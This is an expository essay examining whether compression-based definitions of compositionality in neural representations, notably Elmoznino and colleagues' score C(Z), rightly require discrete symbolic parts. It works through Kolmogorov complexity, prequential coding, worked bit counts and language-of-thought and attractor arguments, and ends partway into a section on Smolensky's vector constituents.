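# The discreteness requirement in compression definitions of compositionality

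## Counting the bits in a neural representation

A system is compositional if its wholes depend in a regular way on their parts and on how the parts fit together. The idea comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the traditional view that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine its meaning. That would explain how people understand sentences they have never met. Researchers in artificial intelligence apply the same word to neural networks. A network with a compositional internal code should be able to handle a picture of a cow on a beach, even if its training pictures showed cows and beaches only separately.

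The principle of compositionality doesn't specify what counts as a part, even in language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* gives the example of "sleeps", which can count as one unit or as "sleep" plus the present tense. A neural network has no words to start from, only numbers. Suppose a network receives pictures of a single object that has one of eight colours, one of eight shapes and one of eight positions, which makes 512 possible scenes. For each picture, one layer of the network produces a list of 30 activations. Together, the lists form a table of 512 rows and 30 columns, or 15,360 numbers. Such a table is called a representation, written Z. In general, it has N rows, one per input, and D columns.

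One way to look for parts in the table is to try to compress it. If colour, shape and position each contribute separately to the numbers, anyone who knows the pattern can write the table down in much less space. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a score that compares the bits needed for the whole table with the bits still needed once each row's label is given. The labels must be sequences of discrete symbols.

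### Shortest programs and two-part codes

Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s, is the usual measure of how long a description has to be. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a finite object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input.

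Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the extremes of compressibility with two strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains it verbatim. With any code fixed in advance, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on the second string is below one in a million.

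K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that this is because a compiler from one language to another has a fixed length, whatever x is. For short strings, that constant can dominate the total. K is also uncomputable, which means no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. In practice, people find upper bounds by producing a description of the string and measuring its length.

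Many useful descriptions are two-part codes, which first state a model and then use it to state the data. Take a string of 8,000 bits made of 1,000 blocks, where a fair coin flip decides whether each block is A = 01101000 or B = 11100101. Copying out the string takes 8,000 bits. A two-part code uses 16 bits to state A and B, then one bit per block to state which comes next. The total is 1,016 bits, plus a short fixed program for the unpacking, which is the same for every string of this type and which the figures below leave out. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Rissanen's 1999 version of the idea, in which the first part describes a set of strings and the second picks one string from the set, using a number of bits about equal to the logarithm of the set's size. Here the set has 2^1000 members, so the second part takes 1,000 bits.

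The same string illustrates conditional complexity. If the program is given the sequence of choices as input, which doesn't count toward its length, it only has to encode the 16 bits for A and B. If it is given A and B instead, it only has to encode the 1,000 choices.

The total length does not determine where the model stops and the data begin. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* notes that a set containing only the string itself always achieves the smallest total, because all the bits go into describing the set and none are needed to pick out the string. The goal is therefore a simple model whose total is nearly as small. How the bits are split is a technicality for plain compression, but it affects a score that divides the total by the length of one part.

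The coin in the example was fair. If A turns up more often than B, the choices cost less than one bit each on average, because a symbol with probability p costs −log2 p bits. The reason is a kind of budget. Codewords can follow one another without separators as long as none of them is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10, 110 and 111. Once the codeword 0 is taken, no other can start with 0, so it uses up half of all the bit strings there are. The codeword 10 uses up a quarter, and 110 and 111 an eighth each. These shares cannot add up to more than one. For codewords of lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, the rule is

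Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1,

which is known as the Kraft inequality. The shortest average message comes from sharing out the budget in proportion to probability, and a share of p buys a codeword of length −log2 p: one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8.

Suppose that 750 of the 1,000 blocks are A. Each A takes −log2(3/4), or about 0.415 bits, and each B takes 2 bits, so the choices require 311 + 500 = 811 bits instead of 1,000. (A coder can treat the sequence as one long message, so rounding up to whole bits adds at most one bit overall.) The model must now also include the number 750, which is one of 1,001 possibilities and takes about 10 bits. Even with this larger model, the total falls to 16 + 10 + 811 = 837 bits.

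The same rule determines how many bits it takes to correct a model's prediction errors. The lower the probability the model gave to the value that occurred, the more bits the correction takes, so a confident wrong prediction takes many bits to correct.

### Why real numbers need a rounding step or a tolerance

All of this concerns finite strings, whereas activations are, at least in theory, real numbers. Shannon (1948) noted in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that a continuously variable quantity can take infinitely many values, so specifying it exactly takes infinitely many binary digits, which no program that halts can print in full.

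Some real numbers with infinitely many digits still have short descriptions. For example, a small program can produce as many digits of π as anyone wants. But programs are finite strings, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are too many real numbers to number this way. Almost every real number therefore has no finite description, not even a program that produces its digits forever. There is no reason to expect an activation to be an exception.

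One way out is to round every number to a grid with spacing δ, the rounding step, and then describe the rounded table exactly. A number between 0 and 1 takes 8 bits at δ = 1/256, if all the grid values are equally likely, and each halving of δ adds one more bit. Written out in full at that step, the table of 512 scenes takes 15,360 × 8 = 122,880 bits. Where a model gives an activation z the probability density p(z), the grid cell around z has a probability of about p(z)δ, so the cost is

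−log2 p(z) − log2 δ.

The second term does not depend on how good the model is. It is easy to overlook because Grünwald codes continuous values "at unit precision", which sets δ to 1 and makes the term zero.

Shannon's solution was to fix a tolerance, now usually called a distortion, and look for the fewest bits that reproduce the data to within it. A lossless description of the rounded table needs extra bits to correct every difference between the model's prediction and the rounded value, down to the last digit kept, whereas a description with a tolerance can leave small errors uncorrected.

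Elmoznino and colleagues round the values in the representation to a precision δ, which makes the number of bits finite. They mention the need for this in what they call a small technical note, and suggest floating-point precision, which computers already use to store such numbers. A convention of computer hardware then determines one of the numbers in the formula, and the choice of δ affects their score as well as the total number of bits.

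### Symbols, grid values and separable parts

After rounding, every activation comes from a finite list of values, but this does not imply that the representation consists of discrete symbols, let alone parts.

Only the identity of a discrete symbol matters. "Red" can be word 2 or word 5 of the vocabulary without any loss, as long as the codebook (the stored list of vectors that stand for the words) changes to match. For values on a grid, distance matters too. 17 is close to 18 and far from 200, so swapping values at random would turn a smooth gradient into speckle. A representation has separable parts when each part makes its own contribution to the whole, under a rule that also works for new combinations.

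In the table of coloured shapes, all of these can be present at once. Suppose the first ten numbers in every row depend only on colour, the next ten only on shape and the last ten only on position. Then 24 lists of ten numbers are enough to generate the whole table. These 240 numbers take 1,920 bits at 8 bits each. Specifying the colour, shape and position for each row takes another 9 bits per row, or 4,608 bits in all. The total, excluding the short program that joins the lists, is 6,528 bits, compared with 122,880 for the table written out.

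Suppose the labels stay the same, but each of the 512 scenes has 30 activations chosen at random. "Red, square, left" still looks like a phrase made of words, but the rows for the red square on the left and the blue circle on the right don't help predict the row for the red circle on the left. The only rule that maps labels to activations is a list of all 512 rows, which is as long as the table. Elmoznino and colleagues discuss a case of this kind, with clusters of activations at random locations. With V words in the vocabulary and M words in a label, the list grows as V^M, whereas a list of separate word vectors grows only in proportion to V. They count the random version as having extremely low compositionality, which seems right because it has symbols but no separable parts.

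Values can lie on a grid without being symbols or forming recombinable parts. The images in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) have 64 by 64 pixels, three colour channels and four levels of intensity, so each image is a list of 12,288 whole numbers from 0 to 3. An image filled with random values would still lie on this grid, but it would have no recombinable parts. The levels also differ from words because they have an order, with level 2 brighter than level 1 and darker than level 3. A coder can ignore that order, as the one in the paper does when its network assigns each level a separate probability, as if the levels were four unrelated labels. Whether a grid value functions as a symbol therefore depends partly on the code.

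The 2026 paper also defines compositionality through compression, but without labels or a vocabulary. Its measure is the number of bits needed to describe the best model of a whole given the best models of its parts. Compression measures of compositionality therefore do not in themselves require the parts to be described in discrete symbols, although the object still has to be a finite string.

The remaining case is a representation that has parts but no symbols. An example is the representation of a lamp that slides along a rail one metre long and dims smoothly, where the first 15 activations depend only on the lamp's position and the other 15 only on its brightness. These are parts in any ordinary sense, because the row for a new pairing of position and brightness can be worked out from an earlier row with the same position and another with the same brightness. But a finite vocabulary can't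 have a separate word for every position on the rail. With eight words for position, each word stands for a stretch of 12.5 centimetres, and the lamp can be up to 6.25 centimetres from the middle of its stretch. Correction bits have to make up the difference. A larger vocabulary shrinks the corrections but lengthens both the codebook and the labels.

In a second network, each of the 30 activations is a smooth but entangled function of position and brightness. A vocabulary fits this representation badly too. Elmoznino and colleagues expect any smooth, continuous representation to score low, because words can only approximate it and the corrections will take many bits. They add that a continuous code with few dimensions might compress such a representation, and that this might lead to an equivalent definition for continuous parts, but they do not explore the possibility and list it among the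 limitations.

The argument about corrections applies to both networks. Most people would agree that the second should score low, because position and brightness don't contribute to it separately, but the first has parts that recombine well. A low score from a definition that requires discrete symbols may therefore mean that a representation lacks parts, or only that its parts take continuous values.

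## How the leading definition uses discrete symbols

The conference paper *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025) requires a compositional representation to be expressive and describable as a simple function of parts. The abstract of the earlier preprint was more specific and required "discrete symbolic sequences with re-combinable parts". Symbols enter the definition through the kind of program whose length it counts.

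### The assumed program

Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program that prints the table Z works in two stages. It first unpacks a sentence for each row, which is a sequence of at most M words from a vocabulary of V words. W is the full list of N sentences. The program then applies a function f, the semantics, to predict each row's D activations from its sentence, and corrects any errors. The words are whatever labels make the program shortest, and don't come from a human language.

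The length of the program is the sum of four terms:

K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W,f).

K(p_w) is the number of bits needed to state a probability distribution over sentences, and K(W|p_w) is the number needed to write the sentences using that distribution. A good distribution can save many times more bits than it takes to state. One of the artificial languages in the paper has 100 words, split evenly among five parts of speech, and only two parts of speech can follow any given word. Stating these facts takes about 262 bits by the paper's formulas. Each word is then one of 40 possibilities instead of one of 100, and takes 5.32 bits instead of 6.64. This saves about 21,150 bits over 16,000 words.

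K(f) is the length of the semantics, including any codebook of word vectors. The last term, K(Z|W,f), is the length of the corrections needed to recover the actual activations from f's predictions. For each activation, f gives the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the correction takes −log2 of the probability of the actual value under that distribution. If the standard deviation reflects f's typical error, a correction takes about 2 bits when that error is one rounding step and about 5.4 bits when it is ten.

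Discreteness first enters through the finite vocabulary. With V words and M places in a sentence, there are at most V^M sentences. All rows with the same sentence get the same prediction, so f can make at most V^M different predictions, however many different rows Z has. For example, a vocabulary of eight words and two-word sentences allow at most 64 different predictions.

Continuous activations rarely match one of these predictions exactly, so the remainder has to cover the difference. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute part of this difference to "continuous parts of Z that can't be modeled as a function of discrete inputs". They compare it to the part of an experience that words cannot convey.

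The other discrete element is the rounding of Z to a grid with spacing δ. A normal distribution assigns probabilities to ranges, not to single grid values, so the paper's synthetic experiments use the Skellam distribution, a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers.

Any program that reproduces activations exactly needs the rounding, whatever the parts are like, but the vocabulary is a choice about the parts. With the same rounding, f could take a short list of finely rounded numbers instead of a sentence, and the total description length would still be finite.

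### From program length to score

The three things the program has to specify, p_w, W and f, are not free choices. The definition takes the combination that makes the total shortest:

K(Z) = min [K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W,f)].

The compositionality score divides this total by the part that is left when the sentences are already known:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = K(Z) / [K(f) + K(Z|W,f)].

The semantics stays in the denominator because someone who has the sentences still needs to know what they mean. Subtracting the denominator from the numerator leaves only the bits for the language and its sentences, so the same score can be written as

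C(Z) = 1 + [K(p_w) + K(W|p_w)] / [K(f) + K(Z|W,f)].

Written in this form, the score cannot fall below 1, and it is high when most of the program consists of sentences. In the table of 512 coloured shapes with separate lists for colour, shape and position, the sentences take 4,608 bits, the lists take 1,920, and no corrections are needed. The score is therefore 1 + 4,608/1,920 = 3.4.

Without the minimisation, adding meaningless words would inflate the score. For example, adding a fourth word to every sentence, chosen at random from eight, would take another 1,536 bits and raise the ratio to 4.2. The definition ignores this program because it is longer than necessary. The minimisation also ensures that the table scores 1 when every scene has random activations. A program with sentences takes 4,608 bits for the labels and 122,880 for the list of rows, whereas a program that just prints the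 rows takes 122,880, so the shortest program has no sentences.

The minimisation makes the score sensitive to near-ties. Two programs can have almost the same total length even when one uses far more of its bits for sentences. A small change, such as a different programming language, can then determine which program is shorter, and this could change C(Z) substantially while hardly changing K(Z).

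Elmoznino and colleagues also define a score for cases where the sentences come from outside. In speech, for example, Z could be a person's neural activity and the sentences could be what the person says. With W^L for the given sentences and f^L for the semantics in the shortest program that produces Z from them, the score is

C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L) = K(Z) / [K(f^L) + K(Z|W^L,f^L)].

This measures a language together with a representation. The same neural activity would score high with sentences that describe it systematically, and 1 with sentences assigned to it at random. The measure is also much easier to estimate because it doesn't require finding the sentences. But the numerator, K(Z), now needs its own estimate, because it no longer comes from the same calculation as the denominator.

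### Smooth representations

In the paper's second worked example, Elmoznino and colleagues expect a smooth, continuous representation to score low because it has a large remainder. The remainder appears in both the numerator and the denominator of C(Z), so the ratio approaches 1 as the remainder grows. They argue this informally and take for granted that the shortest program won't use extra words to spell out the continuous values digit by digit.

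An appendix addresses the related concern that the shortest program for Z might not have the assumed form. According to the appendix, the estimated K(Z) could then be far above the true value, but the assumption is still safe for the paper's purposes because a representation without symbolic structure would be identifiable by its high estimated K(Z), even if that estimate is too high.

This reply is weaker than it looks because they also expect an expressive representation to have a high K(Z), so K(Z) alone can't distinguish a rich set of symbolic scenes from a smooth curve that words fit badly. Looking at how the bits are divided helps, since a large remainder suggests that the words fit badly. But a large remainder can come from random noise, which no program could compress, or from smooth structure, which a program with continuous inputs would compress easily. Distinguishing the two would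 require comparing the estimate with a program that takes continuous inputs, and the definition doesn't include any.

### The proposed estimator

C(Z) inherits the uncomputability of K, so Elmoznino and colleagues propose to look for a short program with a discrete autoencoder, a neural network that converts each row into a sentence and then tries to rebuild the row from it. The encoder chooses the sentence, a second network learns the probabilities p_w by predicting each word from the words before it, and the decoder plays the role of f. For a row z with sentence w, training minimises

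−log p_w(w) − log p(z; f(w)).

Summed over all rows, these two quantities are K(W|p_w) and the remainder. The other two terms, K(p_w) and K(f), are missing from the training objective, so a decoder that memorises an arbitrary list of sentences and rows does as well in training as one that gives each word a stable meaning, even though the memorising decoder has a much larger K(f). The paper suggests that ordinary training may already favour simple networks, and cites some evidence for this. It also suggests encouraging simplicity with small architectures, penalties on large weights, dropout (switching off random units during training) or periodic resets.

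Training is difficult because the encoder has to choose words. Neural networks learn through small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually leaves the chosen word unchanged and otherwise switches it abruptly to another. Vector quantization, one of three methods the paper considers, replaces each encoder output with the nearest vector in a codebook and uses an approximate gradient to train the encoder despite these abrupt switches. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that training is often unstable and can collapse into degenerate solutions.

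Simplicial embeddings make the choice of words discrete gradually. Each position in the sentence starts as a weighted mixture of all the word vectors, and the weights shift during training until one word has nearly all the weight. This makes training easier, but it can become numerically unstable near the end, and it isn't obvious how to assign probabilities to sentences that are still mixtures. Stopping early would also give the decoder more than a sequence of words, because the weights would still be continuous numbers that can carry information about z.

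The third method uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to sample discrete objects in proportion to a reward. They need no approximate gradient, although they require training the encoder and decoder alternately. They also produce a range of good sentences, while the definition needs the best one. Sharpening the reward would narrow the range but make good sentences harder to find.

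### Prequential coding

Once the autoencoder is trained, the lengths of its networks still have to be measured. Writing out every weight would give an enormous number, even for a network that does something simple. The paper uses prequential coding instead, which charges for a network through the data it needed to learn from. The sender and the receiver agree on a training procedure in advance. The sender transmits the first item at full length, and both sides train a model on it. The sender then uses this model to encode the second item, both sides retrain on two items, and so on. If p_i is the model trained on the first i items, the total for N rows with known sentences is

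L = Σ −log2 p_(i−1)(z_i | w_i), for i from 1 to N.

At the end, the receiver has all the data and can reproduce the final model by running the same training on it, so L covers both the model and the data. If encoding the data with the final model would take 100,000 bits and L is 130,000, the model's estimated complexity is the remaining 30,000 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this gap regret and argues that it should not be negative under any reasonable training procedure, since the final model has seen all the data. The gap stays small when the data follow a simple rule, because the model learns the rule from a few examples and then needs fewer bits for each item. It is larger for an arbitrary list, which the model has to learn entry by entry.

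Retraining a neural network after every item would be too slow. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the usual approximation, splitting the data into blocks and retraining the model only between them. Elmoznino and colleagues use the same approximation.

For C(Z), one run of prequential coding on the sentences would estimate K(p_w) + K(W|p_w), and another on the rows given their sentences would estimate K(f) + K(Z|W,f). The score depends only on these two sums, so neither has to be split into model and data terms. Both estimates are upper bounds. If the learner is slow to learn what the sentences mean, the denominator is too large and the score too low. If it is slow to learn the statistics of the sentences themselves, the score is too high. The estimate of C(Z) is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. An autoencoder that settles on poor sentences can also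 make the estimate too high or too low. The paper lists sensitivity to the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data among its limitations.

### Synthetic tables and grammars

The paper computes C(Z) itself only for artificial representations, where the program that generated the data is known. In the simplest case, the generator draws random sentences, looks up a vector for each word in a codebook, joins the vectors end to end and adds a little noise. The standard settings are 1,000 sentences of 16 words, a 10-word vocabulary and 64 activations per row. The rounding step and the noise's standard deviation are both 0.01, and the codebook entries have a standard deviation of 1.

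Each word therefore determines four activations, and the codebook holds 40 numbers. Each number takes about 8.69 bits, so K(f) is 348 bits. The sentences take 1,000 × 16 × log2 10, or 53,151 bits, and K(p_w) is 7 bits. The noise takes about 2.02 bits for each of the 64,000 activations, or 129,515 bits. The score is (7 + 53,151 + 348 + 129,515) / (348 + 129,515), or about 1.41. Without noise it would be about 154. The noise has only a hundredth of the spread of the codebook entries, but it lowers the score this much because the program has to reproduce it exactly.

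The following table gives expected values, calculated from the paper's formulas, for the standard settings and for several changes to them.

| Setting | Sentences (bits) | Semantics (bits) | Remainder (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53,151 | 348 | 129,515 | 1.41 |
| No noise | 53,151 | 348 | 0 | 154 |
| Sentences of 1 word | 3,322 | 5,562 | 129,515 | 1.02 |
| Sentences of 64 words | 212,603 | 87 | 129,515 | 2.64 |
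| 16 activations per row | 53,151 | 87 | 32,379 | 2.64 |
| 160 activations per row | 53,151 | 869 | 323,788 | 1.16 |
| Meanings attached to groups of 4 words | 53,151 | 1,390,560 | 129,515 | 1.03 |

Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether C(Z) agrees with intuition by varying one setting at a time, with ten random seeds each. They found that C(Z) rises with sentence length, because more of each row then comes from combining words. It falls as the number of activations grows, which they attribute to the larger codebook. But at the standard noise level, the remainder accounts for nearly all of the fall. From 16 to 160 activations, the codebook grows by 782 bits and the remainder by more than 291,000.

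The score also falls when meaning attaches to groups of words, as in idioms, because the codebook then needs an entry for every possible group. For groups of four words, it has 10,000 entries, although 1,000 sentences contain only 4,000 groups. The formula puts this codebook at 1.39 million bits, whereas copying out all of Z would take about 556,000. The program that generated the data is therefore far from the shortest one, so the figure isn't really C(Z) as defined. A lower score is still plausible, since a program that copied out Z would score 1.

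The reported score rises sharply and then falls steadily as vocabulary size increases from 2 to 100 words. With the listed settings, however, the calculated score is still rising at 100 words, where it reaches 1.80, and it peaks at around 680 words. The best vocabulary size is also reported to increase with sentence length. Both patterns appear if the remainder is much smaller. When it totals about 1,000 bits, the best vocabulary size is 4 words for one-word sentences and 16 for 16-word sentences. The plotted tables may therefore have contained less noise than the listed settings imply.

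The paper compares C(Z) with topological similarity, a common heuristic that correlates the distances between all pairs of sentences with the distances between all pairs of rows. Topological similarity moved in the opposite direction to C(Z) for both sentence length and the number of activations.

A second family of artificial representations uses grammar. Each word has a vector and a part of speech, and a parser combines the words two at a time according to the grammar's rules. Each rule has its own matrix, which turns two vectors into one. With ten activations, a matrix holds 200 numbers and adds about 1,738 bits to K(f). As expected, the score fell as the number of rules increased. The representations in both families are built from symbols plus noise. The experiments therefore test how the score ranks different symbolic systems, but not how it treats continuous parts.

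### Emergent and natural languages

The remaining experiments measure C^L(Z), with sentences supplied from outside. In one, two neural networks play a game in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to identify it. Each of the 64 objects has two attributes with eight possible values each, and the speaker uses two-word sentences from an eight-word vocabulary. Networks trained this way often communicate well with sentences that bear no systematic relation to the attributes. Earlier work had found that iterated learning makes the languages more systematic. This method periodically resets the networks and retrains them on sentences from the previous generation, which favors languages that are easy to learn.

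Elmoznino and colleagues set K(Z) to 64 × log2 64 = 384 bits and estimated the denominator with prequential coding. Without iterated learning, the score was 1, so knowing the sentences didn't shorten the description of the objects. With iterated learning, the score was higher, and topological similarity gave the same ordering. An ideal language would have one word for each value of each attribute. Its semantics would consist of 16 word meanings of 3 bits each, or 48 bits, for a score of 384/48 = 8.

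The value of exactly 1 calls for some caution because the figure of 384 bits counts each object once, while the dataset contained 50 sentences for every object, or 3,200 pairs. At 6 bits per pair, the objects would take 19,200 bits. Counting each object once can be justified if the learner quickly recognises repeated sentences, since only the first appearance then takes many bits. The paper doesn't explain how it matched the two counts. The choice of count affects the absolute values more than the comparison, because both kinds of language had the same numerator. The objects are symbolic, so the experiment involves no rounding.

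The experiment on natural languages is the only one in which Z comes from a large trained network and has continuous values. Elmoznino and colleagues took 414,010 English image captions and used a model to translate them into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. A multilingual network with 278 million parameters then converted each sentence into a vector to represent its meaning. They scored only the four translated languages, because the network had probably seen much more English than any other language.

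The experiment assumed that K(Z) is the same for all four languages instead of estimating it, because linguists commonly regard languages as equally expressive. It therefore gives only relative scores, with German set to 1. The four languages scored roughly the same, with Japanese slightly higher. Topological similarity was near zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese, the language whose sentences gave the shortest description of the vectors.

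The denominator also leaves out the bits needed to describe the word meanings (the codebook in the artificial examples), although the formula suggests they are included. Learning all the word meanings from about 400,000 captions would have been hard, so the learner started with the original network's word vectors and only had to relearn how to combine them. The appendix on this experiment doesn't state which probability distribution turned errors in the predicted vectors into bits, or which rounding step applied. The rounding step affects even relative scores, because a finer step adds the same number of bits to each language and brings their ratios closer to 1.

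The paper does not estimate C(Z) for a trained network, and no later work appears to have done so by late 2026. In their 2026 paper, Elmoznino and colleagues replaced the definition with one that has no vocabulary, and tested it by generating strings and images. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines trained language models, but with a different measure. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, and estimates the residual left by a first-order description using those features. In all 33 comparisons across models, behaviours and layers, this residual was smaller for the learned features than for randomly rotated ones.

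## Reasons for requiring discrete parts, and the objections

In an appendix, Elmoznino and colleagues explain that they assume symbols because they want to know whether neural representations share properties with conscious human thought. They follow the philosopher Jerry Fodor in taking each thought to be a composition of discrete concepts. The requirement therefore rests on the language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor set out in 1975. It holds that people think in an inner system of symbols that combine by rules, though the system need not resemble any spoken language.

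### Constituents in a language of thought

A well-known argument for the theory starts from abilities that come in groups. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which makes sense if both thoughts contain the same constituents in different places. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) used this to criticise connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They accepted that networks have states that represent things, but claimed that only classical, symbol-based models are committed to representations with constituents that combine by rules.

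The argument requires parts that can be recombined, but not a finite vocabulary. The lamp on its rail, with 15 activations for position and 15 for brightness, meets this requirement because any position can go with any brightness.

In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) list "discrete constituents" first among six properties they associate with a language of thought. They illustrate this property by deleting a word. A writer can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave every other constituent in place. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape, so removing one also removes the other.

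Blanking the first 15 activations leaves the other 15 unchanged, so by this test the lamp's representation has discrete constituents, even though the values within each block vary smoothly. "Discrete" here means separable, whereas in the compression definition it means that the parts come from a finite vocabulary.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also don't make discreteness a condition of compositionality. They think many, and perhaps all, of the six properties are unnecessary even for a language of thought, and they expect only that the properties tend to occur together. They accept that maps are arguably compositional too. Their account gives a reason to look for symbols in a representation, but not to call a representation without symbols non-compositional.

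Researchers disagree about whether human thought has discrete constituents. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that the prediction of the language-of-thought hypothesis fits human cognition poorly, and that the hypothesis better describes how people ought to think. A compression score could contribute to this debate only if it allowed continuous parts as an alternative to symbols.

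### The same part in different places

Another argument for symbols is that a part has to be the same part when it recurs. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call one version of this requirement "role-filler independence". For example, John is the same constituent whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.

Symbols are easy to compare because they either match or don't. Continuous values almost never recur exactly, so comparing them requires a tolerance, which can give inconsistent results. With a tolerance of one centimetre, lamp positions of 20.0 and 20.8 centimetres count as the same, and so do 20.8 and 21.6, but 20.0 and 21.6 do not. Dividing the rail into stretches avoids this because each position then belongs to exactly one stretch. This is a good argument for discreteness wherever a system has to recognise a recurring item, for example to look up a stored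 fact about John.

Parts do not have to be discrete to be combined. In the lamp's representation, the first 15 activations follow the same curve as the lamp moves, whatever its brightness. This rule for position can be reused even if no exact position recurs, and it covers positions between those already seen. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, gives the example of an animal that has seen predators moving at 10 and 20 kilometres per hour and can anticipate one moving at 15. If the speeds were represented by unrelated words, the representation would not place 15 between 10 and 20. Yang still argues that planning, language and logic appear to need discrete symbols, and suggests that the brain translates between continuous and discrete formats.

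Discrete labels don't guarantee reuse either. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that "green" could be a separate constituent of both "green apple" and "green pen" and yet change its identity depending on the noun. In the table where every scene has random activations, each label is discrete but none makes a stable contribution. Reuse is therefore a reason to require that parts contribute in a regular way, which constrains the semantics f rather than the vocabulary.

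### Settling into a symbol

A third argument is that discrete states can recover from noise. It draws on attractors, which are states that nearby patterns of activity move towards and then stay close to. An attractor's basin is the region from which activity moves towards it.

In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) use attractors to explain how a continuous brain could have symbol-like states. The attractors' basins don't overlap, so they divide the space of possible states into separate regions. Each attractor then has a discrete label that distinguishes it from the others and a continuous location, which is a vector of real numbers. The label can be a single symbol or a combination of several.

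Ji and colleagues cite a network that Sussillo and Barak trained in 2013 to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The network developed eight stable points, one for each possible combination of values. A signal that changed one of the three values pushed the network's activity out of the basin around one stable point and towards another. Ji and colleagues also cite recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, where groups of neurons switched abruptly between a few response patterns. A simple classifier identified sounds from the patterns alone with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% from the full activity.

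*AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) describes how a network with discrete attractors can correct a noisy input and retrieve the clean memory. Suppose a memory of the lamp's position picks up an independent, normally distributed error at each step, with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The typical total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10 centimetres after 100 steps. If the memory instead returns to the middle of the nearest 12.5-centimetre stretch after every step, it can end up in the wrong stretch only by moving more than 6.25 centimetres in a single step, which has a probability below one in a billion. The initial rounding introduces a typical error of about 3.6 centimetres, so the discrete memory is more accurate than the continuous one only after about the first 13 steps.

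Continuous attractors, which are smooth lines or sheets of stable states instead of isolated points, offer partial protection against noise. If the lamp's 30 activations lie on a two-dimensional sheet and noise is equally strong in every direction, the network can remove the 28/30 of the noise variance that points away from the sheet. It cannot remove noise along the sheet, because that noise turns one stable state into another. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* suggests that natural networks probably fall somewhere between the discrete and continuous types. Ji and colleagues also allow for some dimensions to settle into discrete states while others stay continuous.

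Error correction is therefore a reason for states to be discrete when they have to last through many noisy steps. But C(Z) is a property of a table of recorded activations, and none of its terms depends on whether a state would recover from a disturbance. Two networks could produce identical tables and get the same score even if only one of them had attractors.

It is also doubtful that settling into discrete states produces compositional parts. *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics* (Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which an image produces a continuous state that then moves in random steps towards one of many points, each standing for a sequence of symbols. In the first test, the data formed 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid, and the sentences had two words, with four possible words in each position. The model learned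 to settle at the cluster centres, and in the example shown, the first word gave the row and the second the column.

The second test used images of single shapes that varied in colour, shape, size and position, with 3,150 possible combinations. Nam and colleagues note that the training objective for the dynamics encouraged discrete states but not necessarily compositional ones, so they added a term that favoured sentences that were informative about the image. To measure the result, they trained a decoder that could only add up separate contributions from the words. It identified horizontal and vertical position about 98% and 99% of the time, but shape only 56% (chance was 33%) and colour 69% (chance was 14%).

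A version that chose the sentence from the initial state, without moving towards an attractor, scored 89% on shape and 93% on colour, and only slightly lower on position. The attractor model also needed an explicit component for choosing symbols during training. In this experiment, then, the compositional structure came from other pressures in training, and on balance the attractors made it harder to learn.

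### What the words leave out

When activity settles into an attractor, the details that distinguished its starting point from others in the same basin disappear. Ji and colleagues use this to explain why experiences seem ineffable, or impossible to put fully into words. If X is a conscious state and Y is its description, they measure ineffability as

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y),

where H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify the state and I(X;Y) is the number of bits the description supplies. For a lamp with 256 equally likely positions, H(X) is 8 bits. A word for one of eight stretches supplies 3 of them and leaves 5 unexpressed. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) makes a similar proposal, tracing the sense of ineffability to a residue of sensory experience that words cannot predict or compress.

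Elmoznino and colleagues apply the same term to the remainder. But something that words omit can still have parts. The lamp's 5 missing bits are finer detail about position, and they combine with any brightness just as the first 3 do. In the standard synthetic example, the remainder is only added noise, not a rich experience. Ineffability results from describing continuous states in a limited vocabulary, so it can't justify requiring such a vocabulary.

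### Constituents that are vectors

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that the constituents of a network's state can be vectors, each spread across many units. His best-known scheme, the tensor product, combines a vector for a role with a vector for its filler, so the whole doesn't need a separate place for each part.

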